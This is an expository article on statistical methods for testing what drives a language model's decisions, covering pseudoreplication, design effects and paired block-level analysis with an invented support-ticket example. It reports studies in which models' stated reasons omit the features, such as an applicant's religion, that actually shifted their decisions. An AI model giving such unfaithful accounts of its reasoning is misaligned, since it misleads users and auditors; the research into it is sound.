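# Block-level paired randomisation tests and Holm correction for claims about what drives a language model's decisions

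## Claims about what caused a model's decision, and the experiment behind them

An attribution claim is a statement that a feature of the input changes a language model's decisions, for example that a customer's job title makes the model more likely to escalate a complaint, or that an applicant's religion makes it more likely to approve a loan. Auditors, developers and researchers make such claims when checking whether a model bases its decisions on the right things. They usually support a claim with an experiment in which they change the feature in the prompt (the text the model receives), run the model many times on both versions, and compare the decisions.

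Block-level paired randomisation tests and Holm correction are statistical methods for analysing this kind of experiment. The randomisation test measures how easily chance could have produced the observed difference. Holm correction limits the risk of a false claim when one experiment tests several features.

An attribution claim is about a model's behaviour. It does not specify which computation inside the model connects the feature to the decision, or which training data produced the behaviour. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) limit the word "explanation" in the same way, to behavioural claims that can be tested by editing the prompt.

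### Why the model's own explanation is not the test

A feature can shift a language model's decision without appearing in the reasons the model gives or the reasoning it writes out before answering. Asking the model therefore takes less work than an experiment but can miss what drove the decision. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4, a model made by Anthropic, 2,500 synthetic loan applications in paired versions that differed in a sentence about the applicant's religion. The model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Where the decision flipped between the two versions, only 12.4% of the responses cited religion as a reason. In one such pair, the model treated a debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in one version but decided in the other that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed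 the same ratio.

A model's explanation of one answer can help predict its answers to similar questions. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, evaluated the explanations of 18 models. They asked five predictor models, some of them also among the 18, to guess how each model would answer a slightly changed question, with and without seeing its explanation of its original answer. Seeing the explanations closed between 11% and 37% of the gap between the predictors' accuracy and a perfect score. But 5% to 15% of the explanations were bad enough that all five predictors guessed wrong. In one case, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve, which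 would again kill the four men.

A model's stated reason is a good source of hypotheses, but an experiment is needed to decide among them. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) had open models choose among candidates with short profiles and say what a rejected candidate's profile lacked. He then inserted a sentence supplying the missing fact and asked again. For comparison, he inserted an irrelevant sentence of about the same length in the same place. This sham edit separates the effect of the content from the effect of changing the text at all. With one set of three models and four candidates per question, the missing fact affected the choice more than the irrelevant sentence did. With three other models, it did not reliably do so. His strongest result was that the irrelevant sentence affected the choice more in the rejected candidate's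 profile than in that of a candidate the model had never mentioned. He would have missed this if he had relied on the stated reasons or run the edit without the comparison.

### One edit, many calls

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) represents a model's decision as Y = f(X, U), where X is the prompt and U is a set of unobserved factors. The researcher cannot see inside f, but can change one thing in X and look at Y again. The paper's example is a sentence about Jordan, who stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report. The researcher inserts "secretly" before "stayed", leaves the rest alone, and checks whether the model's judgement changes.

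This kind of change, called an edit, alters one feature of the prompt and is meant to leave the rest of the scenario unchanged. U includes the randomness of the model's output, so the answer can vary even when X does not. If the answer changes after one edit and one repetition, the edit may have changed it, or the model might have answered differently the second time even without the edit.

The randomness comes from sampling. A language model writes its response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one of them. Raising the sampling temperature evens out the probabilities, so the software draws unlikely tokens more often. At temperature 0, it always takes the most probable token.

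On ordinary servers, responses to the same prompt can differ even at temperature 0, which in principle should make them identical. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025) reports an experiment in which an open model received one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and produced 80 different responses. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens. The responses differed because computers round the numbers they add, so the order of the additions slightly affects the total, and that order depends on how many requests the server is processing together. With this dependence removed, all 1,000 responses were identical.

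A model's decisions tend to vary less than its wording across repeated runs. In *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator*, Ku and Siddiqui (2026) examined data in which models approved or declined 50 cases, three times each at temperature 0. In each of two model families, the decision varied in 2 of 100 combinations of model and case, while the wording of the reasons varied in 40 combinations in one family and 24 in the other. Testers cannot always choose the temperature. For example, requests to Claude Fable 5.2 must omit the setting, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*.

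Researchers can estimate how often a model makes a given decision by sending it the same prompt repeatedly. Each request, together with its response, is a call. The decision rate is the share of calls on a given prompt that end in the decision of interest, such as "approve" or "escalate". With a limited number of calls, the observed rate usually differs from the model's true rate, and the standard error measures the typical size of that difference. For a true rate p and n independent calls on the same prompt, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). At a true rate of 50%, the standard error is about 16 percentage points with 10 calls, 9 with 30 and 5 with 100. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes an experiment with 10 responses per prompt at temperature 1, and Karvonen and colleagues used 30.

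In one investigation by Karvonen and colleagues, Google's model Gemma-3-27B misdescribed a short piece of code in 26 of 30 calls, stating the wrong range for the random numbers that the code produces. The code had two parameters named "max" and "min", which suggested a range that the arithmetic did not produce. With the parameters renamed "a" and "b", the model made the error in 1 of 30 calls. The error rate fell from 87% to 3%, far more than a standard error of 9 points or less could explain.

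All 60 calls, however, concerned one piece of code. They are strong evidence that the parameter names matter there, but little evidence about whether such names mislead the model in other code. A claim about code in general requires testing more pieces of code. Each piece would be a block, which is one scenario (a ticket, a case, a task) with all its versions and all the calls made on them. The block difference is the decision rate in a block with the edit minus the rate in the same block without it. This subtraction removes baseline differences between scenarios. For example, if the model escalates a serious complaint 80% of the time and a trivial one 10% of the time without the edit, that gap is not counted as an effect of the edit.

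### Feature families in ICE-Guard

Researchers usually want to know whether a model gives weight to something general, such as authority or a person's race, rather than to one particular wording. A prompt can convey authority or race in many ways. A feature family is a group of related prompt features about which a researcher makes a single claim.

*When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) applies this idea on a large scale. It introduces ICE-Guard, a test framework with 3,000 vignettes, which are short written cases that end in a decision, across 10 domains including hiring, lending, healthcare and criminal justice. The researchers ran 11 models on them in February 2026 and compared three feature families. A demographic edit changes a name that suggests a person's race, so the defendant "James Smith" becomes "Jamal Washington". An authority edit changes who vouches for something. For example,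 a share is recommended by JP Morgan's top-rated analyst in one version and by a retail investor blog in the other, while revenue, margin and growth stay the same. A framing edit restates the same facts in positive or negative terms.

The experiment measured the flip rate, the share of pairs in which the two versions led to different decisions. Averaged over the domains, it was 5.8% for authority edits, 5.0% for framing edits and 2.2% for demographic edits, but it varied widely between domains. In finance, authority edits flipped 22.6% of decisions and framing edits flipped 20.4%. Authority edits flipped 10.9% of decisions in hiring and 0.9% in education. In customer service, neither authority nor demographic edits flipped any decisions. The researchers conclude that the field has focused too narrowly on demographic bias, and the averages suggest the same.

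These figures are only modestly precise. The 95% confidence interval for authority in finance, roughly the range of true rates compatible with the data, runs from 15.7% to 31.5%. The choice of scenarios also matters. When the researchers built vignettes from real criminal cases and ran GPT-5.2 on them, authority edits flipped 14.0% of 50 decisions, compared with 2.8% for the invented criminal cases. Part of that gap may come from the model, since the 2.8% figure pools all 11 models.

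Unlike a block difference, a flip rate counts a flip from "hold" to "buy" the same as a flip from "buy" to "hold", so an edit that pushes half the cases one way and half the other can have a high flip rate and no average effect. ICE-Guard also calls the model only once per version, so a single flip could come from the edit or from sampling, though the low temperature (0.1 or below) makes flips from sampling less likely. It compares the targeted edits with 20 random changes per vignette, which gives some idea of how often decisions flip when the change isn't targeted.

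### An invented example: escalating support tickets

The following experiment is an invention, with round numbers that keep the arithmetic easy to check. A company uses a language model to decide whether to escalate support tickets to a senior engineer. A researcher suspects that the decision depends on things that should not matter, and tests four feature families:

- authority, with an added statement that the sender holds a senior position
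- urgency, with an added statement that the matter cannot wait
- text format, with the same content laid out differently
- customer name, with one name exchanged for another

Each of the 10 tickets is a block and has five versions: the unedited text and one edited version for each feature family. The researcher makes 100 calls on every version, for a total of 10 × 5 × 100 = 5,000 calls. The decision rate here is the percentage of calls in which the model escalates. The rates for the authority family are as follows.

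| Ticket | Unedited (%) | With authority edit (%) | Block difference (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 40 | 80 | +40 |
| 2 | 30 | 65 | +35 |
| 3 | 50 | 75 | +25 |
| 4 | 20 | 40 | +20 |
| 5 | 60 | 75 | +15 |
| 6 | 40 | 50 | +10 |
| 7 | 10 | 20 | +10 |
| 8 | 50 | 55 | +5 |
| 9 | 20 | 15 | −5 |
| 10 | 80 | 70 | −10 |
| Mean | 40 | 54.5 | +14.5 |

On average, the model escalates 40% of the time without the statement of authority and 54.5% of the time with it, a mean block difference of 14.5 points. These effects are much larger than any ICE-Guard found in customer service, and they are not a forecast for a real system.

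The edit doubles the escalation rate on ticket 1 but lowers it on tickets 9 and 10. Some of this variation is sampling error, since the 5-point fall on ticket 9 is only a little larger than the standard error of either of its two rates (4.0 and 3.6 points). But sampling error is a poor explanation for the gap between +40 and −10 points. The same statement of authority seems to affect different tickets differently, and another 10 tickets would have given a different mean.

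To judge whether 14.5 points support the claim about authority, the researcher starts by assuming that the edit makes no difference to the decision. This assumption is called the null hypothesis. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. It is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true. Researchers commonly reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 0.05. In the loan experiment, Arcuschin and colleagues looked at the applications on which the two versions led to different decisions. If religion made no difference, about half of these should have favoured each version. The imbalance they found had a p-value of about one in a million. However, they had 2,500 applications with one response to each version, whereas the researcher has 10 support tickets with many responses to each.

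The authority comparison uses 2,000 calls, but they concern only 10 tickets. Treating each call as independent evidence about tickets in general would be pseudoreplication, the error of counting repeated measurements of the same thing as independent cases. The analysis therefore needs to estimate how large a mean difference chance could produce across these 10 tickets if the statement of authority had no effect. When the researcher also tests urgency, text format and customer name, the four tests form one correction family, and the analysis needs to account for the chance that any of them might give a false alarm.

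## Why repeated calls are not independent evidence

How much evidence the 2,000 calls in the authority comparison provide depends on the claim the researcher wants to make. The argument against counting them as 2,000 independent observations about support tickets in general has three premises:

1. Calls on a fixed prompt can be independent of one another, given that prompt.
2. The attribution claim concerns prompts beyond the ones tested.
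3. Calls on one prompt share everything particular to that prompt, so as evidence about other prompts they are correlated.

Two events are independent when learning the outcome of one does not change the probability of the other. Suppose the model's true escalation rate on unedited ticket 10 is 80%. A researcher who knows this rate and sees one call end in escalation should still give the next call on that ticket an 80% chance of escalation, so the calls are independent given the prompt.

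Suppose that the true rates on all ten unedited tickets are the ones observed, and that someone picks a ticket at random without telling the researcher which. Before any call, the probability of escalation is 40%. If the first call ends in escalation, the ticket is more likely to be ticket 10 than ticket 7, which the model escalates 10% of the time. The probability that a second call on the same ticket also ends in escalation rises to 50%. The two outcomes are correlated because both depend on the same unknown ticket, even though the first call does not influence the second.

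A researcher making a claim about tickets in general is in this second position. Each tested ticket is one pick from the many that the company could receive, and repeated calls on it give more information only about that ticket. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a paper about models that become broadly harmful after narrow training, computes every statistic within each prompt first and then across prompts, because responses to one prompt share its difficulty, its topic and whatever influence it has on the model. For one of the paper's measurements, counting each response separately would have inflated the effective sample size more than a hundredfold. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a guide to psychological research on language models, lists the same error among the threats to validity. It gives the example of a study that treats 1,000 responses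 from one model as if they came from 1,000 independent participants, and so reports confidence intervals that are too narrow.

### Where the idea of pseudoreplication comes from

The term "pseudoreplication" comes from ecology. Hurlbert (1984) explained it in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments* with an example about maple leaves on the bottom of a lake. A biologist wants to know whether the leaves decompose at different rates at depths of 1 metre and 10 metres. The biologist fills 16 net bags with leaves, places eight at a single spot at each depth, and measures how much organic matter each bag has lost after a month. A significance test on the 16 bags is legitimate, but a significant result shows only that the two spots differ. Two spots at the same depth might have differed just as much. To learn about depth, the biologist has to spread the bags over several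 spots at each depth.

Hurlbert describes the bags as measuring instruments and the locations as the experimental units. In the support-ticket experiment, the calls correspond to the bags and the tickets to the locations. A hundred calls measure one ticket precisely, as eight bags measure one location, but repeated measurements of one ticket or location don't show how much the next would differ.

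Hurlbert defines pseudoreplication as testing for an effect with "an error term inappropriate to the hypothesis being considered". The error term is the estimate of how much the results vary by chance. The same data may therefore be adequate for a narrower hypothesis. No analysis can make the 16 leaf bags informative about depth, because nobody measured a second spot. The ticket experiment does include ten tickets, and the researcher's only mistake is to pool the calls, which discards the information about how much tickets differ. Hurlbert calls this version of the error "sacrificial pseudoreplication", as Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) note in *GYROval*, a benchmark of cultural values in language models.

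The error is common in biology. Hurlbert examined 176 experimental studies and found it in 27% of them, or 48% of those that used inferential statistics. In *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, Lazic (2010) found it in 12% of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and suspected it in another 36%. In *What exactly is ‘N’ in cell culture and animal experiments?*, Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018) sampled animal experiments in which researchers treated the parents and measured the offspring. Of these, 22% replicated the right unit, 46% had pseudoreplication, and the rest gave too little information to tell.

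The case against pooling calls depends only on the correlation between calls on the same ticket, which the researcher can calculate. It does not require the concept of pseudoreplication, which not everyone accepts. Schank, in *Is Pseudoreplication a Pseudoproblem?*, argues that the worry about pseudoreplication comes from misunderstandings of hypothesis testing and statistical independence.

### The case for counting every call

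The strongest argument for treating calls as independent is that the model has no memory of previous calls. Akimitsu (2026) makes this argument in *Wrong and More Confident*, a study of how irrelevant information affects language models. Akimitsu gave 38 models 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, with and without an irrelevant passage, and with and without a request for an explanation. The plan was to call each model five times on each version, for a total of 45,600 calls. Each call was a separate request, and the model received only the text in that request. A person who answers the same question five times may remember the earlier answers or get tired, but a model called this way cannot. Akimitsu concludes that the responses can be read as "a collection of independent draws".

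This argument shows that one call does not influence another, but it does not rule out causes that the calls share, such as the difficulty of the problem. In Akimitsu's study, the share of correct answers without the irrelevant passage ranged from 0.3% on the hardest problem to 98.7% on the easiest. Five separate calls on the hardest problem will therefore almost always produce five wrong answers.

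In Akimitsu, the irrelevant passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.7 points. That standard error is clustered by problem and by model, so it allows for correlation among responses that share either one. Treating the 45,402 scored responses as independent would have given a standard error of about 0.5 points. Averaging the five calls in each combination of model and problem version reduced the number of data points to 9,113 but barely changed the estimated effect or its standard error, so counting the calls separately had added almost no precision.

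Whether calls count as independent therefore depends on the scope of the claim. *Population sampling affects pseudoreplication* (Jordan, 2018), a reply to Lazic and colleagues, makes this point about mice. If a researcher gives one mouse each of two treatments twice, the four measurements are independent evidence about how that mouse responds, but not about how mice in general respond, because they share the mouse's genes, age and environment.

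The same holds for prompts. If an applicant complains that a model rejected her loan because of her religion, the question concerns her application, and repeated calls on it are the right evidence. If the researcher wants to know only whether the statement of authority changes the model's average decision on these ten tickets, 2,000 calls give a clear answer, because the difference is 14.5 points and the standard error from call-to-call variation is about 2.0 points. But a company that wants to know how its model handles tickets will receive tickets other than these ten, and the protocol cannot turn repeated calls on the ten into independent evidence about the others.

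Repeated calls on the same prompt are independent trials for a claim about that prompt's output distribution. Milička (2024), in *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models*, goes too far in the other direction when he holds that such calls are never independent, even at high temperature, because they all sample from the same distribution. But his remedy of varying the prompts as widely as possible is right for a claim that extends beyond a single prompt.

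### The design effect and the effective sample size

A simple formula gives the amount of information lost to correlation. Suppose the researcher draws m tickets at random, makes k calls on each, and scores each call 1 if the model escalates and 0 if it does not. The variance of one call on a random ticket, σ², is the sum of the variance in the true escalation rate across tickets and the variation among calls on the same ticket. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of σ² that comes from differences between tickets. It is also the correlation between two calls on the same ticket.

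To find the variance of the mean of k calls on one ticket, add up the k variances and the covariances of the k(k − 1) ordered pairs of calls, and divide by k². Each variance is σ² and each covariance is ρσ²:

[kσ² + k(k − 1)ρσ²] / k² = (σ²/k) × [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

Averaging over m independent tickets divides this by m. With mk fully independent calls, the variance would be σ²/(mk), so correlation multiplies it by

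design effect = 1 + (k − 1)ρ

The term comes from survey sampling, where Leslie Kish used it for samples that include several people from the same cluster, such as a household or village. Dividing the number of calls by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent observations that would give the same precision:

effective sample size = mk / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

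If ρ is 0, tickets do not differ and every call counts as an independent observation. If ρ is 1, all calls on a ticket agree, so each ticket counts as one observation however many calls the researcher makes. For any ρ above 0, the effective sample size approaches m/ρ as k grows and cannot exceed it.

In the running example, the mean escalation rate on the unedited tickets is 40%, so σ² is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. If we treat the ten tickets' rates as their true rates, their variance around the mean is 0.04, so ρ = 0.04/0.24 = 1/6. With 100 calls per ticket, the design effect is 1 + 99/6 = 17.5, and the 1,000 calls provide as much information as 1,000/17.5, or about 57, independent observations. As the number of calls per ticket increases, this effective sample size approaches a limit of 10/(1/6) = 60. The table shows how little the later calls improve the estimate of the unedited rate.

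| Calls per ticket | Total calls | Effective sample size | Standard error (points) | Standard error if calls were independent (points) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 15.5 | 15.5 |
| 10 | 100 | 40 | 7.7 | 4.9 |
| 30 | 300 | 51 | 6.8 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 57 | 6.5 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 59.7 | 6.3 | 0.5 |

Making 10 calls per ticket instead of 1 halves the standard error. Increasing from 100 to 1,000 takes another 9,000 calls and reduces it by 0.2 points. If the researcher instead spread the same 1,000 calls over 100 tickets that vary in the same way, with 10 calls on each, they would be equivalent to 400 independent observations, with a standard error of 2.4 points.

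The value of 1/6 is uncertain because it comes from only ten tickets. The formula also assumes that the tickets are a random sample of those the claim is about. If the researcher chose tickets because they seemed likely to show an effect, making more calls or applying a design effect would not correct for that selection.

### What goes wrong when calls are the unit

The usual test for comparing two independent proportions shows how large the error can be. The model escalated in 400 of 1,000 calls without the statement of authority and in 545 of 1,000 calls with it. The pooled rate is 945/2,000, or 47.25%. If all the calls were independent and the edit made no difference, the standard error of the difference would be

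√(0.4725 × 0.5275 × 2/1,000) = 0.0223

or 2.23 points. The observed difference of 14.5 points is 6.5 times as large (z = 6.5), which gives a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁰, or one in ten billion. The paired randomisation test, which treats each ticket as one unit, gives 0.027 on the same data. Both values are below 0.05, but a researcher who reported the first would be claiming near certainty about tickets in general from a sample of ten.

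The call-level p-value also depends on how many calls the researcher makes. With 10,000 calls on each version of each ticket and the same escalation rates, z would be 65. The researcher would know more about these ten tickets but would have seen no new ones.

In other cases the call-level test finds an effect where there is none on average. Suppose the statement of authority raises the escalation rate by 15 points on half of the company's tickets and lowers it by 15 points on the other half, so that the average effect is zero. About 75% of random samples of ten tickets will contain more of one kind than the other. In those samples the mean difference is not zero, and with enough calls the test will detect it. The researcher would then wrongly report an average effect on tickets in general. With 100 calls per version of each ticket and escalation rates around 40%, this would happen in about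 40% of samples, whereas a test at the 0.05 level should give a false alarm in only 5%.

Applying the design effect of 17.5 to the call-level test would not correct it. Dividing z by √17.5 gives 1.55, which is too low. The design effect describes how precisely the calls measure the unedited escalation rate, which differs greatly between tickets. The authority comparison subtracts each ticket's own unedited rate, so its precision depends on how much the effect of the edit varies between tickets.

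### How strongly repeated judgments are correlated

The correlation in the running example is mild compared with what researchers have measured. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven open models, with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters, judge whether answers to reasoning questions agreed with the correct answers. Each model judged 250 items that human annotators had already labelled. It judged every item ten times under each of three prompts, at temperature 0.7, for a total of 52,500 judgments across the seven models.

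Zhang and Martinez divided the variance of the acceptance rate across items by the variance that ten independent judgments would produce. They did this separately for correct and incorrect answers, because pooling them would have given an accurate model a high correlation just for accepting correct answers and rejecting incorrect ones.

On the 150 items from the easier part of the benchmark, ρ ranged from 0.50 to 0.93 across the 21 combinations of model and prompt, so ten judgments of an item carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. The table shows results for three of the models under the benchmark's standard prompt.

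| Model | Design effect | ρ | Effective number from 10 judgments | Limit, 1/ρ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 5.53 | 0.503 | 1.81 | 1.99 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.46 | 0.717 | 1.34 | 1.39 |
| gemma-3-1b-it | 8.96 | 0.885 | 1.12 | 1.13 |

Over both parts of the benchmark, treating ten judgments as independent would make the standard error too small by a median factor of about 2.7. Zhang and Martinez used a standard statistical model that assumes independent judgments to estimate how often each language model accepted a wrong answer. Its 95% intervals did not contain the rate calculated from the human labels in any of 42 settings. More judgments would hardly have helped; for the most correlated model in the table, going from 10 to 20 would raise the effective number of independent judgments from 1.116 to 1.123.

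Neither model size nor reasoning before answering seemed to explain the correlation. Zhang and Martinez also asked the models to rate each item's difficulty, but these ratings accounted for at most 35% of the excess variance. A researcher therefore cannot assume that using a larger model or correcting for stated difficulty will make repeated calls close to independent.

These values may not hold for other kinds of decision. The study covered one family of benchmarks, one task, one temperature and no proprietary models, and it extrapolated the limits for an unlimited number of judgments from ten. But if ρ in the support-ticket example were 0.717, as for Qwen3-32B, the 1,000 unedited calls would be equivalent to about 14 independent observations instead of 57.

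### When calls on the same prompt are not independent either

The first premise of the argument can also fail, most simply when a cache stores the model's response and returns it whenever the same request arrives. A hundred identical calls then yield one response and 99 copies. Some services cache only the processing of the prompt and still generate a new response each time, which doesn't cause this problem. Identical wording in long responses at a high temperature suggests that the cache is storing whole responses.

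The model that answers may also change during the experiment. Akimitsu reached the models through OpenRouter, a gateway that spreads requests over several companies hosting the same model. For DeepSeek R1, one host cut responses off at about 4,000 tokens and another at about 16,000. Calls to the first host were more likely to end before the answer, especially on hard problems. Akimitsu therefore excluded hosts with low limits wherever one with a higher limit was available. A provider can also update a model without changing its name. Akimitsu cites a comparison by Chen, Zaharia and Zou of the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models. One model's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%.

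Such a change can bias even an analysis by block. If the researcher makes all the unedited calls on Monday and all the edited ones on Tuesday, an overnight update could shift the rates on all ten tickets, and the shift would look like an effect of the edit. Hurlbert calls chance events that disturb an experiment in progress "nondemonic intrusion" and recommends interspersing the treatments as a safeguard. For calls to a model, this means sending the edited and unedited versions in random order and recording which model and host answered each request.

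At very low temperatures, a model may give the same decision every time it is called on a prompt. The calls are still independent in the strict sense, because once the prompt is fixed, the result of one call gives no further information about another. But every call after the first is redundant. Lowering the temperature does not remove the uncertainty about other prompts and can increase it. Didenko and colleagues cite Evan Miller's warning that lowering the temperature may merely turn variation within prompts into variation between them.

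Suppose a model's rates of answering "yes" to different questions are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. The variance of these rates is 1/12, and the total variance of a single call on a random question is 1/4, so ρ, the ratio of the two, is 1/3. Repeated calls on one question, however many, then give no more information about questions in general than three independent observations would. At temperature 0, the model always gives the more probable answer, so every rate becomes 0% or 100%. The variance between questions rises to 1/4, ρ becomes 1, and repeated calls on one question give no more information than a single call.

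A model does not always use the temperature set in the request. Akimitsu sent GPT-5.5 a request with an unsupported temperature of 1.5, and the gateway accepted it without an error. DeepSeek R1 ignores the setting, and in Akimitsu's pilot it changed its answer on about one problem version in five despite a requested temperature of 0. The variation among the responses is a better guide than the setting.

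### How to find the unit

The unit is whatever someone would sample anew if they repeated the study to check the claim. That is the ticket if they would collect new tickets, or the call if they would make new calls on the same ten tickets. In the second case, the claim covers only those ten tickets.

In the ticket experiment, the calls need to be clustered by ticket because the researcher has drawn ten tickets from a much larger number and wants to draw conclusions about the rest. Didenko and colleagues cite work by Abadie and colleagues, who trace the need for clustering to how a study assigns its treatments and how it samples its cases. *Experimental Designs for Preclinical Neuroscience Experiments* gives a common definition of the experimental unit, the smallest entity to which a researcher can independently assign a treatment. The call would be the unit by that definition, since the researcher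 can decide for each call whether to send the edited or the unedited ticket, but the definition doesn't account for dependence that comes from sampling.

The blocks themselves may not be independent. If a researcher writes ten tickets by filling in two templates, five tickets share each template's structure and tone, and a study with new templates might turn out differently. The same problem arises when all the tickets come from one customer, or from one language model given one instruction. The researcher should then treat the template, customer or generator as the block, or limit the claim to tickets of that origin. Zhang and Martinez avoided a similar problem by using at most one answer to each question, since two answers to the same question would not be independent. Counting the labels in a data file can also overstate the number of distinct items. In one part of *Emergent Misalignment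 Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, 195 identifiers corresponded to only 75 distinct prompts.

A broader claim may need a larger unit. The ICE-Guard experiment used 3,000 vignettes, but the share of decisions that its authority edits flipped differed widely between its ten domains. For a claim about decisions in every domain, the sample size is therefore ten. For a claim about language models in general, the models are units too, and Milička points out that they are not independent either, because developers train them on similar data and sometimes on the output of older models.

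*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends planning the sample size around independent units instead of the number of responses. Doing this before making any calls matters because there are often few units. According to Didenko and colleagues, the usual formulas for clustered standard errors work well only with many clusters, and about 50 is a common minimum. The support-ticket experiment has ten clusters, and even with 11 to 20, a test that should give false alarms 5% of the time gives them 8% to 12% of the time.

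## Separating call-to-call variance from differences between blocks

The ten block differences in the authority comparison vary partly because the model's responses are random and partly because the statement of authority affects some tickets more than others. More calls on each ticket reduce only the first source of variation, so the relative size of the two determines whether the researcher would learn more from further calls on the same ten tickets or from new tickets.

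### What pairing removes

Let p0 be the model's true escalation rate on a ticket without the edit, and p1 its true rate with the edit. The true effect on that ticket is p1 − p0. The researcher sees only an estimate of it, the block difference d, from k calls on each version. The sampling error in each observed rate has a variance of p(1 − p)/k, and the two variances add because the calls on the two versions are separate. If τ² is the effect variance (the variance of the true effect from ticket to ticket), then

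Var(d) = τ² + [p0(1 − p0) + p1(1 − p1)]/k

The second term is the response variance of the two versions, averaged over tickets and divided by the number of calls, k. It approaches zero as k grows, but τ² does not depend on k.

This formula has no separate term for variance in baseline rates, because the subtraction removes those rates. If the researcher had instead edited ten tickets and left ten different ones unedited, with rates as spread out as those in the example, the standard error of the difference would have been 9.9 points, compared with 5.1 with pairing.

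Pairing does not remove differences in the effect between tickets. After the subtraction, ticket 1 still shows +40 and ticket 10 still shows −10. The baseline can also limit the effect, since an edit cannot raise a rate of 95% by more than 5 points.

Miller (2024) brought together standard statistical methods for language model evaluations in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. He treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a larger, unseen population, and splits each score into a mean for that question and a random part that changes from call to call. To compare two models on the same questions, he recommends computing the standard error from the question-level differences. The same calculation works for comparing two versions of a prompt on one model. For grouped questions, such as several about one passage, he recommends clustered standard errors. On DROP, a reading-comprehension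 benchmark, the clustered standard error was three times the unclustered one.

*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) later extended this approach to more than two models, and *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) extended it to benchmarks on which another language model scores the answers. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) packages several of the methods as a Python library.

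### Estimating both parts from ten tickets

The squared deviations of the ten block differences from their mean of 14.5 add up to 2,322.5. Dividing by 9 gives an observed variance of 258 squared percentage points.

The response variance can be calculated from the escalation rates. For ticket 1, with one call per version, it is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.40. The average over the ten tickets is also 0.40, or 4,000 squared points. With 100 calls per version, response variance contributes 4,000/100 = 40 squared points to the variance of a block difference. The estimated effect variance is therefore 258 − 40 = 218 squared points, a standard deviation of about 15 points. If the effects vary roughly normally around their mean of 14.5 points, the statement of authority would lower the escalation rate on about one ticket in six.

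The standard error of the mean effect is √(258/10) = 5.1 points. The researcher can calculate this without separating call-to-call variance from differences between blocks, because the observed variance already includes both.

The split is essential for planning the next experiment, and the subtraction matters most when there are few calls. With 5 calls per version, response variance would contribute 800 squared points, and forgetting to subtract it would raise the estimated effect variance from 218 to about 1,018. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, demonstrated the problem on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, with about 1,000 responses per problem from each model. With only five responses per problem and no correction, his estimates had a relative error of about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled problems. Using more problems did not help because each one carried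 the same bias.

A cache can also spoil the estimate. In Anand's study, the gateway to the models at first returned a stored response in 99.8% of repeated calls, so the response variance appeared zero. In the ticket experiment, such a cache would make every observed rate 0% or 100%. The subtraction would then remove nothing, and the researcher would mistake response variance for effect variance. The standard error from the block differences would still be valid, because it does not depend on separating the two variances.

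One check is to run the unedited version twice and compare the results. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports two sessions in which an unchanged coding agent attempted each of 128 tasks four times. The agent succeeded in 103 of 512 attempts in one session and 97 in the other, a difference of 1.2 percentage points. The standard error of this difference, predicted from the variation within tasks, was 1.4 points, so the observed difference is consistent with that variation.

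Ten tickets give only a rough estimate of τ². If the block differences are normally distributed, a 95% confidence interval for the effect variance runs from about 80 to about 820 squared points. A researcher planning a larger experiment should therefore try several values of τ² in the formulas below.

### More calls or more tickets

With B blocks and k calls per version, the standard error of the mean effect in the running example is

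SE = √((218 + 4,000/k)/B)

The table applies this to several designs, counting calls on all five versions of each ticket.

| Tickets | Calls per version | Total calls | Standard error (points) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 100 | 5,000 | 5.1 |
| 10 | 200 | 10,000 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 50,000 | 4.7 |
| 20 | 100 | 10,000 | 3.6 |
| 50 | 20 | 5,000 | 2.9 |
| 200 | 5 | 5,000 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 5,000 | 2.1 |

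Another 5,000 calls on the same ten tickets reduce the standard error by 0.2 points, while 5,000 calls on ten new tickets reduce it by 1.5. Even unlimited calls on the original tickets would leave it at 4.7. Spreading the original 5,000 calls over 200 tickets more than halves the original standard error.

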